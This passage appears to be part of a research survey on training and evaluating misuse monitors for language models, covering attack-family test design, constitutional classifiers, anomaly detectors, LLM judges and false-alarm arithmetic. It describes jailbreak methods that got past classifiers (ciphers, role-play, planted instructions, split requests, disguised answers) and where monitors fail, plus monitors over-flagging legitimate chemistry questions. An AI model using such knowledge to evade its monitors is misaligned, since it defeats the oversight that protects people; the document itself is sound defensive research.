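*V*₁ is the variance of the true detection rates between families. *V*₂ is the variance within a family, averaged over families. For a family with detection rate *d*, the variance within the family is *d*(1 − *d*).

In the invented example, the eight left-out rates run from 30% to 96%, and their variance is 0.0548. The luck of drawing 100 attacks per family accounts for about 0.0014 of that, so *V*₁ is about 0.0535, a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. *V*₂ is about 0.136. With 1,000 prompts, the builders would get these results:

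| Families | Attacks from each | *V*₁ / *K* | *V*₂ / (*Km*) | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 200 | 0.0107 | 0.0001 | 10.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0053 | 0.0001 | 7.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0027 | 0.0001 | 5.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 3.5 points |

The second term depends only on the total number of attacks, so spreading them over more families doesn't increase it. Even unlimited attacks from the same five families would lower the standard error only from 10.4 points to 10.3.

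The detection rates of real monitors can vary even more between families. At a 5% false-positive target, the rates Tehabsim and colleagues report for MTK have a standard deviation of 28 to 32 percentage points across the twelve families, depending on the language model.

The formula overstates the benefit of adding families if the extra families are closely related, and it doesn't account for the overlap in the test copies' training data.

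A new family also costs more than another prompt, since someone has to find the technique, get it working and label the results. If adding a family costs as much as writing *c* more attacks, the standard error for a given budget is lowest when:

*m* = √(*c* *V*₂ / *V*₁)

In the example, the best number of attacks per family is about 16 if a new family costs as much as 100 attacks, and about 50 if it costs as much as 1,000.

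Builders need more examples of each family if they want to know which families the monitor misses. If it catches 10 of 20 attacks from a family, the 95% interval for its catch rate on that family runs from 30% to 70%. If it catches 100 of 200, the interval is 43% to 57%. Builders can start with 20 attacks from every family and collect more from the families where the monitor does poorly. They should then estimate the catch rate for those families from the new attacks alone, because the monitor will have done poorly on some of them by chance.

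### What learning theory says about training data

Changes in training method have done little for detection of unfamiliar families, so the choice of training data matters all the more. Theory favours a balance between breadth and depth. In 2011, Blanchard and colleagues published what *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019) describes as the first analysis of domain generalisation. They limited the gap between a classifier's average error on its training domains and its expected error on new ones. With attack families as the domains, the simplest form of the bound is:

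gap ≤ *C*₁ √(log(*K*/*δ*) / *m*) + *C*₂ √(log(1/*δ*) / *K*)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*, and the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the type of classifier. More examples per family shrink the first term, but only more families shrink the second. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that replacing the *K* sets of *m* examples with one set of *Km* generally makes the bound larger.

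Unlike the variance formula for test data, the bound doesn't favour spreading a fixed budget over as many families as possible, because that would leave too few examples of each. If the two constants were equal and the logarithms made no difference, the best use of 1,000 prompts would be about 32 families with 32 examples each. Nobody knows the constants for a real monitor, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

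The bound assumes that the training domains and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution of domains. Attackers break this assumption when they choose a technique because it gets past the monitor. The classifier in the theory also receives an unlabelled sample of inputs from the new domain. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) proves that this kind of classifier approaches the lowest possible error as the number of domains, the examples in each and the unlabelled sample all grow. A misuse monitor has no such sample, because it meets the first attacks from a new family one at a time, mixed with harmless traffic.

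### Experiments with deepfake detectors

Researchers who build detectors for fake images and voices face the same choice, with image or voice generators in place of attack families. *D³* (2024) trained detectors on images from one, two, four or eight generators, adding the generators in three random orders, and tested every detector on the same 12 unseen generators. The paper's own method improved steadily on the unseen generators as the number of training generators rose.

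Adding a generator usually adds images too, so a curve like this may combine the effects of breadth and volume. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) separates them by varying the number of sources, the number of generators and the number of samples from each, with three training runs for every combination. Builders of a misuse monitor could do the same by training copies on more families at a fixed *m*, then on more examples of each family at a fixed *K*. Comparing the two curves would show whether the next thousand prompts would help more as new families or as more examples of existing ones.

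Adding data can also make a detector worse. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million samples from the ScaleDF collection to 2.3 million face forgeries, and the detector's AUROC on deepfakes fell by a relative 4.9%. ScaleDF contains 8.8 million fakes made by 102 methods, so a lack of variety in the added data is unlikely to explain the drop. *Venus-DeFakerOne* instead emphasises the quality of the data, the proportions of the different kinds and how well they complement each other.

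*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) trained a detector on a much smaller dataset of 25,000 real images, drawn from a collection covering 50 domains, and 25,000 artificial fakes made by blending images. The detector never trained on an actual deepfake, but it reached an average AUROC of 0.913 on unfamiliar datasets and beat earlier methods trained on a standard deepfake collection. Most of the benefit came from the first 5,000 real images. This may work because many deepfakes share traces of blending, whereas ciphers and role-play have no obvious trace in common. Still, the result suggests that varied harmless data can help as much as more attacks.

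### What adding one family does to the others

Training on a new family can reduce detection of the old ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmful and 800 harmless examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with SAA prompts, the suffix attack that MTK often missed. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts instead. They reset the threshold each time to give a 5% false-positive rate and averaged the results over three banks. Each cell below gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

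| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary harmful prompts swapped in | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA examples swapped in | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the swap raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell by about six points. The average over all twelve families rose only from 72% to 75%. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was no lower than in the control, so the SAA examples themselves don't seem to have reduced it. On Mistral, the swap lowered detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and even detection of SAA fell. Two other versions of the SAA examples lowered detection of the other families on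 Mistral by a similar amount, and one of them reduced detection of SAA to zero.

MTK's scoring method helps explain why one family can affect the rest. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts the bank by similarity to the new prompt and finds the average rank of the *k* nearest harmless examples. If *k* is 3 and those examples rank first, third and sixth, the average is 3.33. MTK then flags prompts whose averages across the layers look unusual for a harmless prompt. Changing the bank can therefore change the score of every prompt, including the harmless ones that set the threshold.

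A few odd examples can change a monitor's results. The pool of harmful prompts contained three entries with formatting errors. Across 50 versions of the Llama-2 bank, MTK tended to rank SAA prompts better when the bank contained more of these entries (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA. Builders who saw only the higher AUROC might have concluded that MTK had learned something about the attack.

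The experiment probably overstates how much adding a family would harm an ordinary supervised classifier. The bank stayed the same size, so the SAA examples replaced others, and they made up a quarter of all the harmful examples. A classifier that trains on the new family without losing old data should be less likely to get worse. Builders still need to re-test every old family after adding a new one, because testing only the new family would have missed the losses on Llama-3 and Vicuna.

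### Early results from image classifiers

Researchers met a similar trade-off while defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The usual defence was to train on altered images, but an attacker can change every pixel a little, change a few pixels a lot or bend the whole image. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in a simple statistical setting a classifier can't be equally robust to all the types of alteration they studied. In their experiments, models trained against several types did worse than models trained against each type alone. On images of handwritten digits, a model trained against three types classified only about 50% of images correctly under attack. Attacks that mixed two types lowered accuracy further.

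*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that they don't mention restarting some of their attacks from random points. Stronger attacks might therefore have lowered their figures further.

Two related studies tested models on types of alteration they had not been trained on. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types and found that training against one type, elastic bending, helped little against some of the others and sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable to them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested 48 trained models on eight attacks, including artificial fog and snow, and concluded that training against more attacks did not easily improve robustness to unforeseen ones.

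These results are a reason not to assume that breadth always helps, but their figures don't apply to misuse monitors. The image classifiers had to name the object in an altered picture, whereas a monitor only has to recognise misuse. The attackers also had full access to the classifier and computed the best alteration for each image, which few users of an AI system can do.

### Generating breadth from written rules

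Builders don't have to collect every example from real attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated most of their training data from a "constitution", a list of rules describing harmful and harmless content. For a monitor aimed at chemical weapons, the harmful list included buying restricted chemicals and the harmless list included school chemistry. The training had five steps:

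1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests in every category on the two lists.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. The team varied the requests and answers by translating them, rephrasing them, applying known jailbreak techniques and combining these changes.
5. They added a pool of ordinary harmless text and trained one classifier on prompts and another on responses.

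This method provides breadth in both harms and techniques. A new rule yields examples of a new harm, and a new transformation can apply to every request already in the data. (Builders can also generate variants of a single attack they have just observed, but that is a way of reacting to a new family.)

The team tested the number of transformations and the amount of training data separately. They first fixed the training text at a quarter of the usual amount and varied the number of transformations. More transformations generally raised detection at a fixed false-positive rate, and this benefit came from variety because the amount of text didn't change. In another test, more training data also helped. The amount of data may matter less for a simple classifier. In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on about a quarter of their data and found that using more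 did not improve it.

Training on a wider range of harmless text also helped. Adding data generated from the harmless rules improved detection by over 40%, even though the classifiers already had a fixed pool of harmless text. The harmless rules covered ordinary chemistry, everyday topics, and harms unrelated to chemistry that this monitor was not supposed to flag. Leaving out any of the three made the classifiers worse.

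#### Held-out tests and refusals

To test the chemical-weapons monitor, Sharma and colleagues applied jailbreak techniques to ten harmful questions. The test included 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these held-out attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. This is strong evidence, with some reservations, that generated data can prepare a monitor for unfamiliar techniques. The team chose thresholds that maximised detection on their jailbreak dataset, which a real operator couldn't do for a future attack. The harms were also familiar, since the constitution described them. And the response classifier did better on the held-out set than on the ordinary one, partly because the unfamiliar jailbreaks tended to produce lower-quality answers that may have looked more suspicious.

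The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They wrongly flagged 26% of difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, compared with 1.5% of easier chemistry questions from another benchmark. A small average increase across all traffic can therefore coincide with many wrongly flagged questions from chemists.

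Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system, 87% lower than the original's. Most of that drop seems to predate the new design, because the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

#### What human attackers found

The best-known human test used a different monitor from the one with few refusals, a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack it before building the chemical-weapons classifiers. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that extracts detailed answers to nearly all the target questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Stopping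 attacks is easier for a monitor that blocks so much harmless traffic, so the result doesn't establish how robust a practical version would be.

A public demonstration in February 2025 tested classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four extracted answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, planted instructions and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. These were all known techniques, so covering a family in training does not mean catching every attack in it. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because they learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough.

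In further testing, attackers got past the old design by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who had read the prompt would understand it. Cunningham and colleagues then used their standard prompt classifier to read the prompt and response together, so the improvement came from letting the monitor read both, not from adding attack families to its training data.

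These attacks give the attacker worse answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of GPQA questions correctly in normal use, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. The gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a version that weakens the model's abilities less.

### Do new attacks recombine old skills?

Training on more attack families is more valuable if future attacks reuse parts of past ones. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that future attacks mostly do. They collected attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024 and extracted 16,901 descriptions of "skills", such as presenting a request as academic research. They compressed these into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills.

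To test the idea, they built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to reconstruct the skills in later attacks from it. Each later skill needed only about five to seven entries on average. As they added more of the earlier attacks, the quality of the explanations rose and then levelled off. They take this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

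They also trained two open models to refuse prompts that combined several skills. The models produced less harmful output under unseen attacks, and covering more skills helped more than adding data. This supports training on varied combinations, although the training improved the models themselves rather than a separate monitor.

The reconstruction test is less demanding than it sounds. There are about five trillion ways to choose six entries from 397, so a dictionary this size might be able to reconstruct almost any prompt. A useful control would be to reconstruct harmless prompts, or deliberately strange techniques that nobody has used. If the dictionary reconstructed those equally well, its success with later attacks would mean little. The test period also lasted only about three months, and people who publish attacks so close together are likely to borrow from each other.

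A stronger test would freeze the 2024 dictionary and apply it to attacks from 2025 and 2026. The claim would be doubtful if many successful new attacks had poor reconstructions, or if reconstructions got steadily worse over time. Even if the claim held, the case for using the dictionary in defence could still fail if a broadly trained monitor missed attacks with good reconstructions as often as attacks with poor ones.

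Anthropic's experience shows how a monitor could offer limited protection even if the claim is true. Attackers got past classifiers trained on a wide range of techniques by combining two known ideas, splitting a request and disguising an answer. Builders should therefore include combinations in the training data and hold others out for testing, even when the monitor has trained on each technique separately.

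## Anomaly detectors compared with supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier learns from attacks that somebody has already collected, however varied they are. In the invented example, a copy trained on seven families missed 70 of the 100 attacks in family H. An anomaly detector learns only what harmless inputs look like and flags whatever departs from them, so it treats every attack family as new. But it measures how unusual an input is, not how harmful, so it can miss a request for a bomb recipe worded as plainly as a request for a bread recipe, and it can flag a harmless prompt in Old English.

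### Scoring an input with harmless data alone

Most anomaly detectors for text turn each prompt into a list of numbers *z*, such as an embedding or a model's activations. Many then use Mahalanobis distance, the measure Qian and colleagues used to compare attack families, to calculate how far a new prompt is from the mean of a large set of harmless prompts. They flag the prompt if the squared distance *D*² exceeds a threshold set on other harmless prompts. If the numbers in *z* are uncorrelated, *D*² is the sum of their squared differences from the mean, each divided by that number's variance among harmless prompts.

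Suppose *z* has two uncorrelated numbers with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 1. A prompt at (4, 0) has a *D*² of 16/4 = 4, and a prompt at (0, 4) has a *D*² of 16/1 = 16. Both are four units from the mean, but the prompt at (0, 4) is more anomalous because harmless prompts vary less in that direction.

Mahalanobis distance works best when harmless prompts form a single cluster. Suppose that *z* is one number, with cookery questions clustered near −5 and programming questions near +5. A prompt at 0 is at the mean, so its distance is zero, even though no harmless prompt resembles it. A nearest-neighbour detector handles this case better because it scores a prompt by the distance to its *k*-th nearest harmless example. That distance is about five units for the prompt at 0 and a fraction of a unit for a typical cookery question.

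### The assumption behind flagging rare inputs

If builders knew exactly how often harmless users and attackers sent each possible input, they could work out the best monitor. Let *p(x)* be the probability of input *x* among harmless inputs and *q(x)* its probability among attacks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no monitor with the same false-positive rate catches more of these attacks than one that flags *x* when:

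*q(x)* / *p(x)* > *c*

The constant *c* sets the false-positive rate. Flagging *x* adds *p(x)* to that rate and catches *q(x)* of the attacks, so the builders should flag the inputs with the highest ratio *q(x)/p(x)*, up to the false-positive rate they allow.

An anomaly detector has no estimate of *q*, so it flags inputs with low *p*.

| Kind of input | Share of harmless inputs | Share of attacks | Ratio |
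|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questions | 98% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Role-play | 1% | 70% | 70 |
| Pasted error logs | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Poems in dialect | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |

When false positives are limited to 1%, the ratio test flags role-play and catches 70% of the attacks, while a detector that flags the rarest inputs reaches the same limit by flagging error logs and poems, and catches none of the attacks.

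A supervised classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs estimates *q* / (*p* + *q*), which increases with the ratio *q* / *p*. It can therefore come close to the best test for the families it trained on. For a new family, *q* is different and the estimate may be badly wrong.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, show that an anomaly detector also makes an assumption about attacks, though a hidden one. They define density relative to a reference distribution *r*, so that *h(x)* = *p(x)* / *r(x)*, and call *x* anomalous when *h(x)* is at most some level *ρ*. Now suppose a classifier has to separate harmless inputs from samples of *r*, mixed in the proportion 1 to *ρ*. The probability that *x* is harmless is:

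*h(x)* / (*h(x)* + *ρ*)

This is above one half exactly when *h(x)* is above *ρ*, so flagging low density is the same task as separating harmless inputs from samples of *r*. Steinwart and colleagues point out that Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly take *r* to be uniform. Using these methods therefore amounts to assuming that attacks are spread evenly over all possible inputs. In the example above, a quarter of attacks would fall in each row, so the rarest rows look most suspicious.

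Whether attacks are evenly spread depends on the features, and stretching one feature or switching to another embedding makes an even spread uneven. The result also justifies training a classifier on artificial anomalies, as long as the builders generate them from a suitable *r*. An *r* that resembles real attacks should work better than a uniform one.

### Limits that more data can't remove

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no anomaly detector that judges one input at a time works against every possible kind of attack, even with perfect knowledge of harmless traffic. Such a detector gives each input a score, and many different inputs get the same one. An attacker could send only some of the inputs at each score, in proportions that give the attacks the same distribution of scores as harmless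 traffic. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would then catch 1% of the attacks, no better than flagging inputs at random. Real attackers are unlikely to arrange their attacks this way, but the proof means that a claim to detect "anything unusual" is too broad.

Some error is provably unavoidable when harmless inputs and attacks overlap. For example, a chemistry teacher and a poisoner can send the same question, and a monitor that reads only the question has to classify both the same way.

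In practice, estimates of the harmless density can also be badly wrong. Image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that such probabilities alone can't identify inputs that resemble the training data. Some researchers replied that house numbers might really have high density among such photographs but occupy too small a region ever to turn up. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models estimated the density badly, because nobody would expect to find a house number in a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, however large.

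*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs as its data grows. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) sets out the theory at greater length, including several proofs that learning is impossible in certain settings, as well as conditions under which it is possible. Some assumptions of the impossibility proofs may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches more positive results by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. The theory gives builders a reason to name the attacks a detector is meant to catch and to test it on those.

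### Trust The Typical

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers have to depart from normal language to get past a language model's safeguards, so an anomaly detector with a good description of normal prompts should catch attacks that nobody has seen. They trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 prompts described as safe and on no attacks.

T3 converts each prompt into embeddings with three different models. Around each harmless reference prompt it draws a ball just large enough to reach that prompt's *k*-th nearest neighbour. It then computes four numbers for each new prompt in each embedding:

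- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any of the balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density counts how many of the balls contain it, scaled by *k* and the number of reference prompts.
- Recall uses a ball around the new prompt, drawn to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test, and gives the share of reference prompts inside.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt.

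T3 uses twelve numbers to represent each prompt. It fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers for harmless prompts. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of its training points. New prompts that fit the model badly get high anomaly scores.

#### Results

The paper's main claim is that its detector produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. It describes its main error measure as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the reported numbers fit a different measure, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector lets through 95% of safe ones. For example, in a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The table uses this second definition and gives results for the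 one-class version of the detector.

| Source of harmful prompts | AUROC | Missed at 5% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| WildGuardMix, test part | 0.888 | 36.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 did best on offensive posts and worst on several sets of harmful requests, which are closer to what a misuse monitor has to catch. It still did far better than simpler anomaly detectors. On AdvBench, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 and a nearest-neighbour detector had 0.42. Both are below 0.5, meaning these detectors tended to score the harmful requests as more typical than the harmless prompts, possibly because AdvBench requests are short and plainly worded.

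#### Harm or a change of dataset?

In most of these tests, the safe prompts are instructions and questions from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the harmful ones come from each benchmark. A detector could therefore do very well on OffensEval by telling tweets from instructions, without recognising any offence. This is a serious possibility, since a classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* identified a prompt's dataset from activations with 89% accuracy.

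WildGuardMix could have settled the question because it includes harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from their usual collections. They also counted a WildGuardMix prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or "adversarial", so harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak counted as attacks. Both choices would favor a detector that flags prompts for their unusual form.

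T3's recall and coverage features also depend on the other prompts under test. In an experiment, hundreds of harmful prompts from one benchmark arrive together and are each other's neighbours, whereas in real traffic a new attack may arrive alone among thousands of harmless prompts. Removing these two features raised the share of harmful prompts missed from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four datasets. Much of T3's advantage could therefore disappear in use, unless builders can compute the features without relying on attacks arriving in bulk.

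The paper's best reply is a test on OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly and toxic prompts they should refuse. T3 missed 25% of the toxic prompts and reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.931 for DuoGuard, a released supervised monitor. Because the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, this is evidence that T3 can do more than recognise a dataset. However, the researchers first retrained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the test shows that it can learn a particular kind of borderline prompt from examples, but not that the general version would avoid flagging such prompts.

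T3 also detected HILL, a jailbreak that turns harmful demands into a student's innocent-looking questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, missing 2 of 46 attacks. That is impressive for an attack designed to look ordinary, but the safe prompts again came from a different source, this time Dolly. Testing T3 on harmless questions rewritten in the HILL style would show whether it detects the harm or the style.

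On hh-rlhf, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts, T3 and every other method scored about 0.5, no better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the preferred answers, many of which contain profanity, and conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe data. Their training data may not meet this standard, because the paper's appendix lists hh-rlhf as a source of the 40,000 prompts.

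### Detectors that add some knowledge of harm

Two anomaly detectors for models that read both images and text also use some information about harm. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method called Learning to Detect.

In the first stage, a linear classifier at each layer of the model estimates the probability that an input is unsafe. These classifiers trained on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, with no jailbreaks. The method keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate and collects their outputs in a list *S*. In the second stage, an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, trains on the lists from 320 safe inputs. It rebuilds similar lists well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the anomaly score is the squared error between the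 list and its reconstruction *Ŝ*:

*δ* = ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖²

The idea is that a jailbreak may make harm undetectable at the model's final layer but leave traces in earlier layers. On average, the probabilities for jailbroken inputs fell between those for safe inputs and those for plainly harmful ones.

An autoencoder applied to the outputs of harm classifiers detected six unseen attacks with an average AUROC between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models. Its weakest result was 0.88, for an attack called MML on one model. Replacing the autoencoder with a simple threshold for each layer lowered the average AUROC to between 0.86 and 0.88. Giving the autoencoder raw activations instead of the classifier outputs caused the largest drop in performance. This fits the theory, since the harm classifiers focus the detector on unusual activity related to harm.

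An anomaly detector built on a supervised classifier's features can't detect anything those features don't capture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises such detectors for this reason. A classifier of cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs, and these may not help to detect an aeroplane. Some misses are acceptable in a misuse monitor, because it doesn't need to flag every strange input.

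*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on harmless pairs of images and text and on artificial attacks made from them. It makes the attacks in three ways: by mismatching the image and text, by inserting harmful concepts from a list based on safety policies, and by adding templates that disguise a request. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, these three transformations are the builders' choice of *r*. The detector adds up a score for each kind of departure. Its AUROC on three jailbreak benchmarks was about 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.92 for detectors that used only one of the scores.

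Both papers share T3's weakness, since their harmless test inputs come from one family of datasets, MM-Vet, and their attacks from others. Jing and colleagues addressed this weakness directly in another test, in which they made the harmless inputs longer, more complex or more like templates, without making them harmful. SelfGuard caught 99.1% of attacks in this test but wrongly flagged 20.2% of the harmless inputs, while the five detectors they compared it with flagged between 27% and 40%.

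### Training with known anomalies

Training a detector without known attacks seems wasteful if builders already have some. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 anomaly detection methods on 57 datasets, most of them tables of numbers from fields such as medicine and finance. With labels for just 1% of the anomalies, most methods that could use labels beat the best method that used none. Among the methods that used no labels, none was significantly better than the others.

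This supports using known attacks, but the labelled anomalies and the test anomalies came from the same datasets, so the comparison is closer to testing on familiar families than to testing on a family left out of training. In further experiments with artificial anomalies, the best method that used no labels for a particular type often beat methods that used them. The exception was anomalies that form clusters, which a method can learn from a few examples. Attacks that share a technique probably resemble these clustered anomalies, so labels should help a lot with known families and less with new ones.

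Outlier exposure tries to get the benefit of labels without tying the detector to particular anomalies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on normal data and on a large, varied set of other data, then tested them on anomalies from neither. For an image classifier, the training loss was:

loss = usual loss on normal data + *λ* × outlier loss

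The outlier loss penalises the classifier for being confident about any outlier, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Outlier exposure improved detection of unseen anomalies in images and text. For a misuse monitor, the outliers could be attacks from many families, and the method would then be much like training a supervised classifier on broad data.

However, the choice of outliers matters. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that detectors trained on outliers made by altering normal images failed on certain datasets. Liang and colleagues found that adding unsafe inputs to the autoencoder's training did not consistently help, perhaps because their harm classifiers had already learned from such inputs.

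Known anomalies can even make a detector worse at finding new ones. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors at the same false-positive rate and measured:

relative scoring bias = detection rate of one detector − detection rate of a baseline

If the baseline trained only on normal data and the other detector also trained on some known anomalies, a negative value for a new anomaly type means that training on the known anomalies made that type harder to detect. Experiments have found both positive and negative values. A detector that learns to look for one kind of anomaly can become less sensitive to others. Builders of misuse monitors can run the same comparison for each left-out attack family, with an anomaly detector as the baseline, to check where the extra training data helps.

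### Language models as judges

A third approach is to describe misuse in words and ask a general language model whether a prompt qualifies, without training a monitor. Mariaccia and colleagues tested this with BELLS, a benchmark of 990 direct prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They asked general models whether each prompt was harmful and compared the models' answers with those of specialised monitors.

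| Monitor | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful requests caught | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

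(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. The order here matches its results for individual harms.)

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no plain requests for the same harms, apparently because it had learned to recognise the features of jailbreaks. The general models did well on both because they could judge the content, but their performance varied across harms. GPT-4 caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but only 30% of those that the benchmark classed as harmful requests for expert advice. A written policy might have helped, since the simple question didn't define "harmful".

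The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4 because it did the first round of labelling, before two human experts reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts. The models in the table also date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. More recently, Kimi K3 beat Alfano and colleagues' trained probe on short requests but not in long sessions.

A judge, like any monitor that its users can't retrain, may do worse on new jailbreaks than on old ones, so it needs to be tested on attacks written after its training ended.

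BELLS also suggests a reason to use a judge even when the judge is the same model it protects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had classified as harmful in a separate query, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the model to judge each prompt before answering would have stopped some of these answers.

### The arithmetic of alarms

All three approaches have to work in traffic where attacks are very rare. Suppose 10 million conversations include 100 attacks. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100,000 false alarms. If it catches 76 of the attacks, about the average for left-out families in the invented example, only about one alarm in 1,300 is genuine.

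If *π* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *α* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is:

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

The table applies this at several false-positive rates, on the generous assumption that the monitor still catches 76 attacks at each.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
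| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 14 |

The 20% row is close to SelfGuard's false-positive rate on unusual harmless inputs, and the 5% row uses the rate behind T3's results. Even a monitor that caught all 100 attacks would improve these ratios by only about a third. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, but anomaly detectors struggle to do this because a large service receives many unusual but harmless inputs.

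Network security faced the same problem earlier. Researchers had proposed many anomaly detectors for finding intruders, but operators mostly used systems that looked for known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue that this is because machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than things unlike any of them. A spam filter is trained on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after training only on ordinary traffic.

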